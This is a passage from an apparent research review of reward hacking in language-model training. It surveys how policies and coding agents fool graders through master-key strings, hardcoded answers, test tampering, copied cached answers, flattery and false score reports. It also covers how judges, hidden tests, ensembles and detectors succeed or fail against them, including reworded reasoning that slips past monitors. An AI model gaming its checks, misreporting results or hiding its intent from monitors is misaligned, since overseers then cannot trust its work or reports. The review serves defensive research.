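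Grading differs from Go in some ways that help the defender. The Go attackers trained only to win and could consult the defender's own network while choosing moves, whereas a policy trained against a grader sees only its grades and can also earn them honestly. Tseng and colleagues could only retrain KataGo or change its network, while a developer can also give a grader a reference answer or hidden tests. In other ways, Go should be easier to defend, because the legal moves are few, the programs are superhuman, and a loss is obvious. The win rates probably don't carry over to graders, but in Go a new attacker beat a defense that had handled all its previous opponents, and RubricArmor's rubrics have not been tested against a new attacker.

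### What repair in rounds depends on

Developers can repair a manipulation only after someone notices it. The training reward won't reveal it, because a successful manipulation raises the reward just as real improvement does. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), policies trained with GPT-4o mini as the judge earned sharply rising rewards, while their grades from a stronger panel of judges rose much less and leveled off. Detecting a manipulation requires another grader, and a good one is usually too expensive to run on every response. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o regrade responses to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint.

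*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) studies how to spend a limited number of such checks during training. It recommends starting with the groups in which the fewest responses pass, and penalizing any hack found there. If a check shows that the only passing response in a group of eight is a hack, lowering its reward from 1 to 0 makes all eight rewards equal, and the policy learns nothing from the group. Lowering the reward to −1 instead puts the hack 0.875 below the group's average, as far below as it had been above. On programming tasks, this combination removed the hacking with half the labels from the stronger verifier. The method cannot help with a manipulation that also fools the stronger verifier.

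Repairs must also come faster than new discoveries. This is easier in training, where a developer can pause the run to repair the grader, than on a public leaderboard or a live filter, which usually has to keep working. The search for exploits also has to keep up with better models. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, attacked 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. Claude Sonnet 4 passed the tests on 22.4% of the tasks with a patch that behaved differently from the correct one, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so on 57.8%. Some of those differences may be harmless, but the rates were 8.2% and 21.8% when counting only differences on cases that the bug report describes. Zhong and colleagues suggest using a hacker from the same generation as the policy because the two would tend to find the same exploits, which is plausible, but they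 did not test it.

Repairing a grader after each manipulation is found works only if the harm done before the repair is tolerable. Peng and colleagues say that rapid response alone may be inadequate where a single failure could cause serious harm. In training, the damage is often only a wasted run, and the developer can return to an earlier checkpoint. But Zhong and colleagues cite research in which models that learned reward hacking went on to misbehave in other ways. If that happens, fixing the grader will not correct the model's behavior.

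Finally, repairs must not reject honest work, and the loops' most visible failures have been of this kind. On Terminal Bench, the share of honest attempts that passed fell from 76.1% to 65.2% in the first study by Zhong and colleagues. On KernelBench, their final verifier at first rejected every honest attempt, because the loop had checked its repairs against a single reference solution that didn't use a standard method most honest solutions relied on. Loosening two of the defenses brought the pass rate back to 98% without letting any of the collected attacks through. But when the researchers loosened the fifth-round verifier in the same way, the success rate of Gemini's own attacks rose from 0% to 61%, which showed that much of that version's apparent strength had come from rejecting everything.

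Zeng and colleagues avoided most of this damage by replaying many known honest solutions after every repair and having a model solve the task from scratch. After the last round, 91.2% of honest attempts passed with these checks, compared with 71.2% without them. Rajan found similar problems in tests that a model had written to block exploits. Of the tests that gave a clear result, 61.9% rejected the correct solution. A judge reported that such tests had repaired seven of eight tasks, but running the tests confirmed only one repair. When Rajan later required each test to accept the correct solution and reject the wrong one, the method produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in a public training set.

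Developers can run such checks on code, but most rubrics have no equivalent. RubricArmor confirms that a revised rubric lowers the grade of the manipulated response, but it relies on a model to judge whether the rubric still grades good responses fairly. RubricArmor's better accuracy on ordinary pairs suggests that most repairs were sound. However, when Rajan's judge classified a test as blocking an exploit, it was wrong in 30 of the 61 cases that could be checked by running the test.

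## Changing how the grader works

Repairing a grader in rounds depends on someone finding each manipulation, and the repaired grader usually still reads the whole response. Other designs reduce how much of a response can affect its grade. A program that compares only the final number with a reference ignores the surrounding text, so flattery, planted verdicts and confident explanations cannot change the result, including explanations nobody has invented yet. The program's designer only has to check the few inputs that can affect the grade, while a defense trained on examples has to recognize an open-ended set of manipulations.

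### When a judge has the last word

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, argues for this approach after running self-improving agents for several months, mostly on contract and compliance review. In these systems, a language model called the optimizer repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that score best. Wahi lists eleven ways the scores misled the optimizer.

In one early prototype, an optimizer revising the prompt of a judge that rated code from 1 to 5 replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge then returned text without ratings, and the software silently filled in a 3 for each missing one. Human ratings were closer to 3 than to the judge's usual 4s and 5s, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system adopted the placeholder. In another case, the optimizer filled every explanation with vocabulary that the judge favored. The share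 of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at finding defects.

The code judge's exact agreement with the reference ratings for 54 code directories started at 46.3%, and four rounds of changes to the prompt's wording never raised it. Making the judge write its reasons before its score then raised agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%. Wahi concludes that effective changes remove an option from the model instead of asking it to behave differently.

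The judge matched 80% of the ratings in the 15 directories used to tune it, but only 51.9% of the ratings in all 54. Wahi attributes the gap to overfitting, which probably explains part of it. But people rated only 15 of the directories, and a model calibrated to their ratings labeled the other 39, so some of the gap may come from the change of labeler.

Wahi's remedy keeps a judge but lets fixed checks overrule it. A program limits the size of each proposed change, scans it for instructions to read files, and confirms that the prompt still works. The system then reruns the agent and reverses any change that lowers its pass rate. In about 50 iterations, these safeguards rejected or reversed 13 changes. Six of these had the judge's approval but made the agent worse, in one case cutting its pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. The evidence is a field report on one family of models, and the optimizer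 edited prompts instead of training a policy.

### Leaving out the question

Zhao and colleagues tested a very simple way to narrow a judge's input. They removed the question from the prompt and left only the response and the reference answer. The table shows how often two judges accepted the ten master keys, on average:

| Test set | Qwen2.5-72B, with question | Without | Qwen2.5-7B, with question | Without |
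|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 87.6% | 0.0% | 12.8% | 0.7% |
| MATH | 78.7% | 2.8% | 22.1% | 6.1% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 54.0% | 0.0% | 3.9% | 0.0% |
| Multi-subject RLVR (general questions) | 51.4% | 4.9% | 9.0% | 0.2% |
| NaturalReasoning | 62.3% | 50.1% | 15.2% | 2.3% |

On mathematics, deleting the question protected the larger judge almost as well as special training had protected Master-RM, and it needed no examples of manipulation. But in the last row, the 72B judge still accepted half of the empty responses when it had no question to solve, so the researchers' suspicion that large judges solve the question themselves can't explain that result.

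Zhao and colleagues recommend leaving out the question for mathematics but urge caution elsewhere, because a judge often needs the question to tell whether two answers mean the same thing. For example, whether "the first one" matches the reference answer "copper" depends on the question. They report only false-positive rates for this change, so we don't know how many correct answers it causes the judge to reject.

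### Extracting an answer and scoring it with a program

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, divide the grader's work between a language model and a program. Their policies answer questions about pictures, and each question has a rubric. One question shows a diagram of a power plant and asks which component uses coal and water to make steam. The grader handles it as follows:

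1. A language model, the extractor, reads the question, the response and the criterion, but not the correct answer or the picture.
2. It copies out the component that the response names, or returns an empty string if there is none.
3. A program compares the result with "Boiler" and computes the credit.

Hiding the correct answer prevents the extractor from copying it, and hiding the picture makes it harder for the extractor to work out the answer itself. The programs can compare text, mathematical expressions, times, lists and positions in a picture. They may check only values stated in the response, not the extractor's opinion of whether the response is right. About 61% of the criteria can be checked this way. For the rest, a judge compares the response with a written reference, also without seeing the picture.

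Yu and colleagues tested the design on 1,000 abnormal responses, 250 of each of four kinds. Some gave no final answer, some were off topic, and some were wrong but plausible. To write the adversarial ones, the researchers first searched for patterns that earned undeserved credit, and settled on three. One pattern replaces the answer with an impressive description, the second claims that elaborate mathematics leads to the answer without stating it, and the third reasons well but picks the wrong option. The table gives the accuracy on ordinary responses and the false-positive rate on each abnormal kind:

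| Grader | Ordinary responses | No final answer | Off topic | Wrong but plausible | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full design | 95.0% | 11.5% | 1.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
| Without the program | 95.3% | 15.1% | 1.9% | 7.1% | 21.2% |
| With the picture visible | 94.9% | 14.1% | 2.1% | 6.6% | 18.7% |
| With nothing hidden | 94.6% | 15.7% | 1.9% | 7.5% | 22.4% |

In the power plant example, an adversarial response called the boiler the "main heat exchange vessel". A judge gave the response full credit because the description fit. The extractor found no named component, so the program gave it no credit.

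The full design had the lowest false-positive rate in every column, with almost no loss in performance on ordinary responses. But most of the differences are small, and it still gave undeserved credit on 18.0% of the adversarial tests. On these tests, the false-positive rate was 21.4% for criteria scored by a program and 13.7% for criteria left to the judge. These rates are only roughly comparable because the two groups of criteria cover different things, but they show where the design remains weak. A response can still mislead the extractor that supplies the program's input, even though it can't cause the program itself to make a wrong comparison.

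### Classifying instead of explaining

Huang and colleagues think xVerify resists manipulation partly because it outputs only a verdict, which leaves no written reasoning for a response to influence. They also suspect that training on verdicts alone teaches a verifier to ignore style, whereas a model that learns to write whole explanations picks up more irrelevant cues.

General-Verifier, a 1.5B model trained to verify answers by reasoning about them, did worse, which fits this account. It accepted 22.1% of the wrong answers that began with a claim of correctness and 18.1% of the gibberish, while xVerify's 3B version accepted 0.2% and 0.0%. But the two models also differ in size and training data.

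Zhao and colleagues had the same judge models reason step by step and took the majority verdict of five attempts. Qwen2.5-7B's average rate of accepting the master keys rose from 12.6% to 40.4%, and its rate on GSM8K rose from 12.8% to 87.6%. Qwen2.5-72B's average rate, however, fell from 66.8% to 50.9%.

Reasoning can also make a judge more accurate, as Wahi's reordered prompt showed for code quality. xVerify skips reasoning and seems to be slightly less accurate as a result. It recognized 78% of the correct answers that a rule-based verifier had rejected, while General-Verifier recognized 86%.

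Huang and colleagues prefer to grade answers with rules first and use a model to check only the answers that the rules reject. With an ordinary reasoning model as the second grader, this combination raised a policy's average benchmark score from 55.0 to 57.3. But the model still grades every manipulated response that fails the rules, so the combination can be fooled almost as easily as the model alone.

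### Tests the policy cannot see

Programmers can check code with tests that its author never saw. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) measured how well such tests expose reward hacking. They gave coding agents 154 hard programming problems in folders where the agents could read and edit the visible tests. They withheld 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, without telling the agents. A program that hardcodes the visible answers should pass the visible tests but fail the hidden ones.

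Three commercial agents from 2025 (OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI) produced 14 solutions with this pattern. Seven were reward hacks, and three were heuristics, shortcuts that work for many inputs but do not solve the problem. The other four were false alarms. They were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case, and each failed only one hidden test.

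Hidden tests also missed some bad solutions. On three problems, Claude Code wrote a heuristic that passed all the visible and hidden tests because the two sets were too similar. Among the 145 problems with sound tests, no solution with memorized answers passed the hidden tests. On the nine problems whose tests were faulty or rejected valid answers, three of the nine reward hacks passed every test.

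Gabor and colleagues found that a language model reading the code detected manipulation better than hidden tests did. On the problems with sound tests, GPT-5 caught every known case and raised one false alarm, and adding hidden tests helped very little. However, the comparison included only 12 confirmed cases, and contest programs are short and easy to inspect. Hidden tests also cost less to run, and persuasive text inside a program does not affect their results, though it could mislead a model.

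The expected answers also have to stay hidden from the agent. In Wahi's early runs, agents with access to files found cached results from earlier evaluations and copied the expected answers. An agent passed all 47 cases in a contract suite this way. The same agent passed 68.1% when Wahi ran it in a clean environment without tools.

### Several graders at once

Developers sometimes average the scores of several reward models, called an ensemble, because the others may not share a flaw found in one. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested this on the models of that time. Ensembles resisted reward hacking better than single reward models. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately (pretraining is the long first stage of a language model's training) generalized better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. Neither kind eliminated reward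 hacking, because all the members made some of the same errors.

A simple model shows why adding members doesn't solve this. Suppose that the score from grader i is

score_i = quality + shared error + own error_i.

If graders' individual errors are independent, averaging 16 graders reduces the typical size of those errors to a quarter, but leaves the error they share unchanged. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves more generally that as an ensemble grows, a policy trained against it converges to the policy favored by the ensemble's biased average. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that disagreement between the graders contains no information about an error they all make.

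Recent training runs are consistent with the theory. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a policy on grade-school mathematics, with rewards based on the judgments of several models instead of reference answers. The reward was smoother than with a single evaluator, but late in training it kept rising while the policy's accuracy fell. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), a doubt shared by a jury of judges led the trained model to refuse. The paper also cites evidence that models from different developers make increasingly similar mistakes.

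Ensembles should still help against flaws specific to one grader. For example, Adv-RM's attacker found weaknesses in three reward models that hardly carried over from one to another. Ensembles offer much less protection against master keys, which fooled judges from several companies.

### What fixed checks get wrong

A grading program applies its check exactly, even when the check is a poor substitute for what the developer wanted. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes tasks in which a model must infer a general rule from labeled examples. Models trained with automatic checks often list each example's label instead of inferring the rule. In one of the paper's experiments, the verifier's reward rose while correctness fell. The model had satisfied the check as written, without fooling a judge.

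*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) measured such gaps in a setting where the right decision and the real reasons for it are known exactly. A verifier that checked only the decision was no better than chance at choosing a faithful explanation over an unfaithful one. Another verifier, whose rules were out of date by one rule, got about 10% of the 124,416 possible cases wrong. Wahi's file-reading scan has a similar weakness because it recognizes only known phrasings.

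Fixed checks can also reject good work. One of Wahi's programs required an extracted passage to share at least half its words with the reference, so it rejected correct answers that shortened a long clause with an ellipsis. The rule-based verifiers that Huang and colleagues tested also rejected correct answers, and did so more often as the work became more varied. They rejected 14% of correct answers on average, but 22% on a harder dataset and over 40% on general science questions. On a public test of verifiers, Zhao and colleagues measured 67.0% accuracy for the rule-based math-verify and 94.5% for Master-RM-7B.

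Many qualities can't be checked by a program. Yu and colleagues left 39% of their criteria to a judge, and Wahi says three of the eleven failures have no deterministic remedy. In one of these, an agent correctly flagged an illegal 36-month contract term, but the judge failed it for not flagging a stray semicolon instead. Narrower designs can limit what a judge reads, but essays, advice and most conversation still need a judge to grade them.

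### Manipulations the designers had not planned for

Researchers tested most of these designs only against manipulations they already had. Zhao and colleagues removed the question and replayed their ten known strings. Yu and colleagues made their test harder by searching for weaknesses, but they then tested three fixed patterns instead of letting an attacker adapt to the finished design. The agents in *EvilGenie* were free to cheat in any way, but they received no reward for passing the hidden tests, so nothing reinforced the heuristics that passed.

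xVerify faced a better test. Its makers were a different team from the one that wrote the 13 patterns, and the policy that Huang and colleagues trained against it could have discovered others but did not. That clean run is limited evidence, because the same 7B policy also failed to exploit an untrained 1.5B verifier that accepted 23.6% of empty symbols. Huang and colleagues suspect that the policy was too weak to find the flaw. Ensembles faced the same kind of test in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, and the policy found something that fooled all the evaluators.

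Wahi discovered one safeguard against unanticipated manipulations by accident. The contract suite contained a badly written case whose expected answer treated an ordinary period as a fatal violation. No honest analysis would produce that answer, so the perfect scores showed that the agents had copied the answers. Wahi now plants such cases and investigates any perfect score. This can expose a leak by any route, including one nobody has thought of, unless the agent recognizes the planted case and fails it on purpose. It would not have exposed the optimizer that filled explanations with words that raised the judge's scores, because that trick did not require access to the answers.

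## Whether detectors recognize manipulations they were not trained on

A planted case can expose leaked answers even if nobody knows how they leaked. Most other manipulations can't be exposed this way, so a developer usually needs a detector trained on examples to catch them. The four views first differ on what such a detector can learn. If different manipulations share a feature, the detector can learn it from a few families and recognize it in the rest. Otherwise, it can recognize only the manipulations it was trained on and some rewordings of them.

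Researchers have looked for several features that different families of manipulation might share. A manipulated response may lack something that honest ones contain, as the master keys lacked an answer, or it may produce an unusual pattern inside the reward model that scores it. An agent that cheats may also admit it in its written reasoning. Each feature seems to appear in some families but not others, so the results depend heavily on which families a study leaves out of training.

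### Six models as detectors

RH-Detect, the merged benchmark that Quan and colleagues published in October 2026, has 92,761 records in six categories: padding and other ways of gaming style, flattery, gaming an evaluation (for example by hardcoding the expected answers), interfering with the computer environment, tampering with the code that computes the reward, and deception. The detector experiments used 5,021 responses from six of the eleven datasets, and about half of the responses were reward hacks. Those datasets contain every category except flattery.

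Quan and colleagues tested six models as detectors without training them for the task. In that sense all the manipulations were new to the models, although the prompt named several kinds to look for, including tampering with tests. The table compares the two datasets that contain long records of agents using tools, MALT and TRACE, with the other four. Accuracy is the share of responses classified correctly, using the same cut-off for every model.

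| Detector | AUROC, all responses | Accuracy, MALT and TRACE | Accuracy, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 0.962 | 80.2% | 96.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.960 | 82.5% | 95.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (without MALT) | 0.960 | – | – |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.936 | 81.2% | 91.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.890 | 76.2% | 88.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.817 | 83.0% | 73.6% |

General-purpose models can therefore recognize a lot of reward hacking without special training. But four of the five models with complete results were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on the tool-use records, and the share of hacks they caught fell by 25 to 28 points. The two groups of datasets also differ in length, in the kinds of hack they contain and in who labeled them, so tool use itself may not be the cause of the drop.

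The same four models were at least 98% accurate on tampering with reward code, where the record shows that the agent rewrote a test. They did worst on interference with the environment, at 54% to 72%, but that category had only 43 examples.

### Leaving out one source at a time

Quan and colleagues tested whether training carries over to unfamiliar data by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, to answer YES or NO when asked whether a response was reward hacking. They trained on five of the six datasets and tested on the sixth, repeating this until each dataset had been left out once. They averaged the AUROC after training over three runs.

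| Dataset left out | What it contains | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown-Code | An arithmetic game with a test file that the agent can rewrite | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Jozdien | Code problems and literary questions | 0.745 | 0.984 |
| Matonski | Computing tasks with the expected answers within reach | 0.977 | 0.982 |
| MALT | Agents on software and research tasks | 0.881 | 0.937 |
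| TRACE | Coding agents | 0.716 | 0.742 |
| School of Reward Hacks | Short tasks that openly state a flawed metric | 0.869 | 0.729 |
| Average | | 0.859 | 0.895 |

Five of the six datasets improved, but the overall average rose only because of Jozdien. The average of the other five fell from 0.882 to 0.878.

Leaving out a source does not always leave out a family of hacks, because several datasets contain the same kinds. Countdown-Code was the only one of the six with tampering of reward code, so leaving it out also tested the detector on a held-out family. The detector passed with an AUROC of 0.999, but the untrained model already scored 0.969, which makes this weaker evidence than it appears. When School of Reward Hacks was left out, the detector got much worse at recognizing its two categories, gaming of style and gaming of evaluations, even though both remained in the training data. As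 with the two kinds of token swap that Tamber and colleagues compared, category names were a poor guide to whether detection would carry over.

Quan and colleagues do not identify the cause of that drop. School of Reward Hacks is the largest of the six, so excluding it left the least training data, 2,354 examples. But the run that excluded Jozdien had only 2,707 examples and showed the largest gain, so the amount of data is probably not the main reason for the drop.

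The trained detectors also made their mistakes with more confidence. Log loss, which penalizes confident errors most, rose from 0.550 to 1.373 on average. On Matonski, accuracy fell from 93.0% to 82.7% even though AUROC improved slightly, because the detector still ranked hacks above honest responses but its scores had shifted relative to the cut-off. A developer could use labeled examples to move the cut-off, but none exist for a manipulation that nobody has seen.

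Detectors trained with reinforcement learning may generalize better. Quan and colleagues trained the same small model to reason first and then state a probability p that the response was a hack. The reward was 1 − (p − y)², where y is 1 for a hack and 0 for an honest response. With School of Reward Hacks left out, the AUROC rose from 0.862 to 0.879. This was a single run, and the gain was not statistically significant.

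Training did not carry over at all between free-form responses and multiple-choice questions, in which the detector judges the answer that someone chose:

| Training data | AUROC on free-form responses | AUROC on multiple-choice questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.783 | 0.587 |
| Free-form responses | 0.997 | 0.445 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 0.492 | 0.999 |

Each detector was nearly perfect on its own format and no better than guessing on the other, so the detectors had not learned a general concept of reward hacking. The test is a little unfair, though, because flattery appears only in the multiple-choice questions, so changing the format also changed the behaviors to be detected.

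The 0.997 in this table also shows how much familiar sources help. For that test, all six free-form datasets contributed training examples. When the test dataset was new, the average was 0.895. (The first figure pools the datasets and the second averages them, so the gap is only approximate.)

### An auditor inside the reward model

All these detectors read text. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for the shared feature inside the reward model. A reward model turns a response into several thousand internal numbers and then reduces them to one score. Two responses can get the same score for different reasons, and the internal numbers may still show the difference.

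Their method, published in February 2026, trains two models against a fixed reward model. The Hacker is a language model that tries to earn high scores without being caught, and the Auditor is a small network that estimates, from the internal numbers, the probability A that a response is genuine. If R is the reward model's score, the Hacker's reward is

R + λ · log A,

where λ sets how much detection costs. (A further penalty keeps its responses close to ordinary language.) If A is 1, the second term is zero, and as A approaches zero the penalty grows without limit. The Auditor trains on the Hacker's latest responses and on older ones that had fooled it.

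Some of the Hacker's high-scoring responses are good, so Beigi and colleagues needed a rule for identifying exploits. Each prompt came with a preferred and a rejected response, and they took the difference between the two responses' internal representations as the direction of real improvement. They counted a Hacker response as an exploit if it outscored the preferred response while moving in some other direction. The Auditor's average AUROC fell only from 0.82 to 0.79 on a test in which the exploits followed the direction of improvement and the genuine responses did not, so it had not merely learned this rule.

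Once trained, the Auditor stays fixed and adjusts the reward for an ordinary policy:

gated reward = R · A^γ.

Among responses that the reward model scored highly, its scores for genuine responses and exploits were almost the same, at 0.91 and 0.89. The Auditor gave the genuine responses an average A of 0.89 and the exploits 0.21. The exponent γ sets how severe the gate is. With γ = 2, a response with an A of 0.89 keeps 79% of its reward, and one with an A of 0.21 keeps 4%.

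With Llama-3.1-8B as the policy, the gate cut the rate of flattery (giving up a correct answer because the user disagrees) from 67.6% to 36.4%. Average summary length fell from 341 tokens to 157, and code gaming, in which the policy hardcodes outputs or alters tests, fell from 56.9% to 18.4%. Retraining the reward model on the Hacker's responses lowered all three less, to 43.1%, 184 tokens and 32.3%. These results are stronger evidence than detection scores on a fixed set, because the policy would have earned more reward by fooling the fixed Auditor.

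Each Auditor had trained on the manipulation it was meant to stop, so Beigi and colleagues also tested each one on the other two. On its own manipulation, an Auditor's AUROC was between 0.79 and 0.84. Flattery and length carried over to each other almost fully, at 0.75 to 0.77. Transfer to or from code gaming was weak, at 0.55 to 0.62, not far above guessing. The next table shows what happened when each Auditor gated the reward of a policy:

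| Auditor trained on | Flattery | Average length | Code gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Auditor | 72.4% | 347 tokens | 61.3% |
| Flattery | 38.4% | 178 tokens | 48.2% |
| Length | 42.1% | 162 tokens | 51.6% |
| Code gaming | 54.8% | 246 tokens | 19.6% |
| All three | 39.2% | 165 tokens | 21.4% |

Even the mismatched Auditors seem to help with code gaming, and Beigi and colleagues call this transfer "weaker but still meaningful". I would discount it, because limiting training without detecting anything gives similar numbers. In their main experiments, Llama-2-7B started from almost the same figures as in the first row, and a penalty for drifting from the original model reduced them to 57.6%, 271 tokens and 47.9%. Multiplying rewards by numbers below 1 also weakens training, so an Auditor that is close to guessing could have much the same effect. The transfer between flattery and length is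 much larger than this effect and is good evidence of a shared feature.

Both of those manipulations exploit what human raters tend to like, which may be why they leave similar patterns in a reward model. Code gaming exploits a test instead. With only three manipulations, though, it's hard to know where the boundary between the two kinds lies.

Exploitation generalized further than detection did. A Hacker trained only on code gaming flattered users 58.7% of the time, up from 36.2%, although it was never rewarded for flattery. A developer who had seen only code gaming could therefore end up with a policy that also flatters users and an Auditor that hardly detects the flattery.

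### How the split decides the answer

Detectors of attacks on language models show most clearly how much test results depend on which attacks researchers leave out of training. These detectors protect models rather than graders, but researchers train and test them in the same way. Akhi (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, built 5,441 artificial prompts in 16 categories and fine-tuned a small classifier to separate attacks from harmless requests. The classifier was right every time on a random tenth of the prompts held back for testing. Akhi then trained it without disguised text (for example in an encoding), instructions split into pieces, or attacks in other languages, and its accuracy on a test set that included these three types fell to 75.5%.

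The perfect score is weak evidence that the classifier generalizes, because 70% of the held-back prompts shared their first 50 characters with a training prompt. The 75.5% score also overstates how well it recognized withheld attacks, because the test set included harmless prompts and known types of attack. Labeling every prompt an attack would have scored 66.0%. Akhi's figures for each type imply that the classifier caught about 45% of the withheld attacks. It caught 88.1% of the split instructions but only 18.2% of the disguised text.

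Nayan, Ji and colleagues got the opposite result with a similar-sounding test in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026), which concerns attackers who question a chatbot repeatedly to make it reveal its hidden instructions. They left one of four attack families out of training at a time, and their detector, AdvGuard, still caught 99.98% of the attacks from the missing family on average, with no false alarms.

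The detectors differ most in their inputs. Akhi's classifier takes the wording of a single prompt, which is what a disguise changes. The part of AdvGuard that Nayan and colleagues tested this way takes a map of a user's queries rather than their wording. The map links each query to the most similar earlier one and records the strength of each link. An attacker who keeps rephrasing the same request builds up a large cluster of linked queries, whether a person, a search algorithm or another model does the rephrasing. All four families work by repeated attempts, so they produce the same kind of cluster.

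AdvGuard also has more evidence for each decision because it waits until a cluster contains 30 queries. In three tests with real conversations, it caught all of the attacks when it used clusters, compared with 69% when it used only the part that reads one query at a time.

Withheld families were a much harder test in Akhi's study than in that of Nayan and colleagues. Akhi withheld attacks that change what the classifier reads, while the families that Nayan and colleagues withheld produce queries in different ways but with the same pattern. An attacker who knew about AdvGuard could try to break this pattern by making the queries less alike or by spreading them over several accounts, which the study excludes. The test with withheld families did not include such an attacker.

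Akhi also found that a few examples can close the gap but cause false alarms. Adding 24 attacks of the two main withheld types to the training data raised accuracy from 66.7% to 96.5% on a test of those types and harmless prompts. But on a separate set of harmless requests written in disguised text, the share the classifier correctly accepted fell from 92.0% to 9.3%. It had mostly learned to reject disguised text, because the training data contained no harmless prompts in that form.

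For graders, this suggests looking for traces that many manipulations have to leave. For example, the policy that Zhao and colleagues trained ended up giving nearly every question the same two-word response. A monitor that compared responses with each other would have detected this without being given that response in advance, although it might miss a manipulation that varies between responses.

Some evidence from AI agents supports the same conclusion. In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a review of the agents' records missed 33 of 505 confirmed reward hacks. None of the 33 came from the three tasks where a hack necessarily left something to inspect. On another task, twelve models reported a score of about 0.85 for a system whose true score was 0.46.

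Hand-written rules work best when an exploit can't avoid leaving a trace. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) uses rules that check command logs and look for changes to protected files. A rule that checks for file changes catches any exploit that has to change a protected file, including exploits nobody has anticipated. The paper warns that new strategies may escape its current rules, and an exploit that leaves the protected files unchanged is an obvious candidate.

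### When the opponent chooses the family

Most of these studies report detector performance averaged over the families or sources they left out of training. That average is the right measure if future manipulations come in the same proportions, but an opponent will prefer whichever family evades the detector.

Suppose a developer tests a detector on five held-out families of manipulations and it misses 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 80% of them. The average miss rate is 18%, so the developer reports that the detector catches 82% of unfamiliar manipulations. An opponent who tries each family a few times and keeps the best one gets through 80% of the time. If the developer adds fifteen more families, each with a miss rate of 1%, the average falls to about 5%, but the opponent still gets through 80% of the time.

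The opponent doesn't need to plan this. Suppose a policy uses the five original families equally often, and training makes it imitate whichever manipulated responses escaped detection. In the first round, 18% escape, and 89% of those belong to the fifth family. If the manipulations in the next round have the same mix of families as those that escaped, 71% escape, and in the round after that nearly 80% do. Real training is more complicated, and the policy must produce the fifth family at least occasionally for this shift to start.

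Judging a detector by its worst family can also be too pessimistic. That family may be one that no real opponent would find, and a result for a single family often rests on few examples. In the experiment by Quan and colleagues, the lowest AUROC for any left-out dataset was 0.716 before training (TRACE) and 0.729 afterward (School of Reward Hacks). The worst-case score therefore improved slightly, even though training made detection much worse on one dataset. It seems best to report every family separately.

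Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested three released prompt-injection detectors, each with a fixed cut-off chosen to flag about 1% of ordinary harmless prompts. The detectors missed between 1% and 97% of attacks, depending on the kind of attack.

On the attacks they missed, the detectors estimated the probability of an attack at 1% or less on average. Developers sometimes plan to send doubtful cases to a person, but this would not have helped, because estimates that low would not have marked the missed attacks as doubtful.

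Calibration error, a common check on confidence, measures how far stated probabilities are from actual frequencies. One detector's calibration error was only 0.06 over all texts but 0.91 on the attacks alone. The test contained 60 attacks and 778 harmless documents, so even complete failure on the attacks could have added only about 0.07 (60/838) to the overall error. Reward hacks may be just as rare early in training, in which case an overall average would also hide failures on them.

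### What written reasoning gives away

An agent that writes out its reasoning may mention that it is looking for a way around the tests. Such admissions could help a detector recognize new exploits, because they can accompany exploits of almost any kind. Two studies have measured how much detectors depend on these admissions.

In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) collected 331 command-line tasks whose tests an agent can pass without doing the work. They told three leading models to look for such shortcuts and recorded 3,632 successful hacks. GPT-5.4 then rated how suspicious three versions of each record were: the full record, one with the reasoning reworded to remove open references to hacking, and one with only the commands and their results.

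In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns used these records to train a detector with 14 million parameters, small enough to run on a laptop. Their 2026 study estimates that it costs about one ten-thousandth as much per record as GPT-5.4. The last column of the table gives the share of hacks caught when each detector may flag 5% of the other records:

| Detector | What it reads | AUROC | Hacks caught |
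|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Full record | 0.968 | 82% |
| GPT-5.4 | Reasoning reworded | 0.947 | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 | No reasoning | 0.917 | 44% |
| Small detector | Reasoning reworded | 0.947 | 83% |
| Small detector | No reasoning, after training with it | 0.621 | 9% |
| Small detector | No reasoning, in training or testing | 0.763 | 23% |

The first row is probably too favorable. Belenky and colleagues point out that the full records still contain the instruction to hack, and that a simple word-counting program can score about 0.97 by reading just the first two steps. About a third of the reworded records also still mentioned the assignment. When Belenky and colleagues removed those records, GPT-5.4 did about as well on the rest (0.951), so those mentions do not explain its results.

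The small detector depends on reasoning far more than GPT-5.4 does. When Belenky and colleagues had another model reword the reasoning in 30 hacks that the small detector had caught, the detector missed seven. GPT-5.4 still ranked hacks well from the commands alone, but it missed more than half of them at a cut-off strict enough for practical use. According to Bercovich and colleagues, rewording hurt detection most for exploits that look most like honest work, such as a method that is far too simple but happens to pass.

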